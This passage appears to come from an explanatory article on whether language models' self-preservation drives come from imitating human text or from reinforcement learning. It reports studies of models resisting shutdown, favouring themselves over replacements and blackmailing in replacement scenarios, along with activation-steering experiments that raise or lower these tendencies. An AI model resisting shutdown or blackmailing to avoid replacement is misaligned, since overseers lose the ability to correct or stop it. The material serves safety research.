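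The evidence is stronger for the fall by the end of training. Between the first stage and the end, 13 tasks stopped getting instrumental answers and 3 started. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The share of instrumental answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%.

The exact percentages are less reliable because another language model judged the answers. A second judge agreed with it only 55% of the time at step 200, barely better than chance, but 88% of the time at the end. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Models often reason longer as reinforcement learning goes on, so some late responses may have ended before the model decided what to do, which would make the measured final rate too low.

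Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training narrows a model's behaviour to the patterns that earn rewards. Resisting shutdown earns no extra reward on a maths problem. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more instrumental. It doesn't show what would happen if models were trained on long jobs that fail when interrupted, where training should favour resistance most.

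Results from the test in which models judged their own replacement seem consistent with this, but the comparison is harder to interpret. Qwen3-30B's Instruct and Thinking versions come from the same base model, and the Thinking version, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, favoured itself less than half as often. But Migliarini and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen3-8B, which favoured itself in 42% of scenarios with reasoning switched on and 86% with it off. Both results came from the same trained model, so training can't explain the difference. Much of the gap between the two larger models may likewise come from reasoning before answering, rather than from reinforcement learning having changed their preferences.

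### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that often occurs with a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request. Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the second measured its tendency to refuse requests. Researchers could remove that direction by setting the second number to 0, or strengthen it by setting the number to 4. In a real model, a direction combines thousands of numbers. Changing activations like this is called steering, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

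*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied this method to Google's Gemma 3 27B. Removing the direction for refusal raised the share of answers affirming self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Weakening the model's identity as an assistant had a similar effect through a separate mechanism.

This fits the view that later training holds back a tendency the model already had. But the higher figure may partly measure agreeableness, since a model that can't refuse may go along with all sorts of suggestions, including that it wants to survive.

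The same study reduced blackmail by steering the model with a direction derived from its responses to Zen koans, the paradoxical stories and questions that some Buddhists use in meditation. This lowered the rate of blackmail in a replacement scenario by 46 percentage points, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 2.4 points. The direction was distinct from the one associated with self-preservation, so blackmail seems to have fallen without a change in how the model represented its own survival. If so, a model's statements about wanting to survive may be a poor predictor of whether it will blackmail someone, and changing one may not change the other.

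Davaripour tried steering on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in September 2026. The model chose between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left a process running. He calculated which change in the activations would most raise the score for KEEP relative to STOP. When a detector recognised a shutdown scenario and the model preferred KEEP, he pushed the activations in the opposite direction.

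On new scenarios, steering the model along the chosen direction changed its answer to only 2 of 192 shutdown questions and to none of the questions about other subjects. Each scenario appeared twice, with the options in a different order, and each change occurred in only one of the two orders, so the model may have been close to undecided. The procedure could also try five strengths of steering and keep the smallest that worked. No comparison gave another direction five tries, so it's unclear how much the choice of direction mattered. Davaripour describes the effect as small and highly selective, and says that a preference for KEEP doesn't show a motive to survive.

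Neither study shows how training created these directions. Researchers could apply the same methods to copies of one model saved during training, such as those of OLMo 3, to see when a direction appears and whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Whether an imitated drive is safer

A self-preservation drive learned by imitation is probably easier to remove than an instrumental one. If the drive came from examples, better examples can weaken it, and training on a few million tokens of advice made a large difference in Anthropic's tests. The drive may also depend on cues that rarely occur in ordinary work, such as a secret affair and a deadline.

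Training can suppress a model's instrumental motive to survive, but if its goal still makes survival useful, the model can derive that motive again in a situation the training didn't cover. To prevent this, developers would need to change the goal or add another goal that outweighs it, even on large tasks.

But an instrumental motive should lapse once the task is done, whereas a model playing a character who fears death may go on resisting. Developers can also estimate when an instrumental motive will be strong from what the agent stands to lose, but they would find it much harder to list every cue that might make a model act like a machine from a film. If the experiment on refusal did uncover a hidden tendency, later training may only have suppressed it, so anyone able to alter the model could bring it back.

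An imitated drive for self-preservation can do as much harm as a real one, as Shanahan and colleagues warned. Removing both would not prevent every harmful plan. The Hugging Face attack was mainly about how a test was scored, and METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Imitation can also make it easier for rewards to produce resistance. The earlier agent earned 9 points instead of 5 by disabling a shutdown. If, without training on human text, it tried this only once in 10,000 attempts, it would need about 2,500 updates before it resisted more than half the time. If stories had already taught it to try this in 20% of attempts, it would need only two updates.

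But if the designers credit the agent with the points it loses by being shut down, training makes resistance rarer, regardless of where the agent got the idea. For current models, a self-preservation drive learned by imitation therefore looks easier to manage than one produced by optimisation, as long as later training doesn't reward it.

### Separating human text from rewards

All the language models in these studies learned from human text, and most also learned from rewards. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would need agents trained without human text, only some of which earned more reward by staying on.

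| | Staying on doesn't affect reward | Staying on increases reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text | Imitation could explain resistance | Imitation, reward or both could explain resistance |
| Trained without human text | Neither imitation nor a direct reward could explain resistance | Reward could explain resistance |

None of these studies compares the two conditions in the bottom row. Thorstad's coin-collecting agents come close to the right-hand condition, because they can learn without human text to press a button that lengthens the game. But the button is part of the game, and an agent can learn to press it without understanding what being switched off means.

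The bottom left condition matters most for the claim that self-preservation is a byproduct of optimisation in general. Tice and colleagues' filtered model doesn't meet it, because it was still trained on text by people who wanted to live. An agent trained without language couldn't read a shutdown notice, so it would have to learn about shutdown in a simulated world, perhaps by seeing other agents stop working when someone pressed a switch. Researchers would then give it its first chance to block its own switch. If it blocked that switch more often than switches that had no effect on it, that would be good evidence that a learned goal can lead to self-preservation without stories or a direct reward for staying on. If it didn't, the result would count against that claim only if the agent could plan well enough to know what the switch would do.
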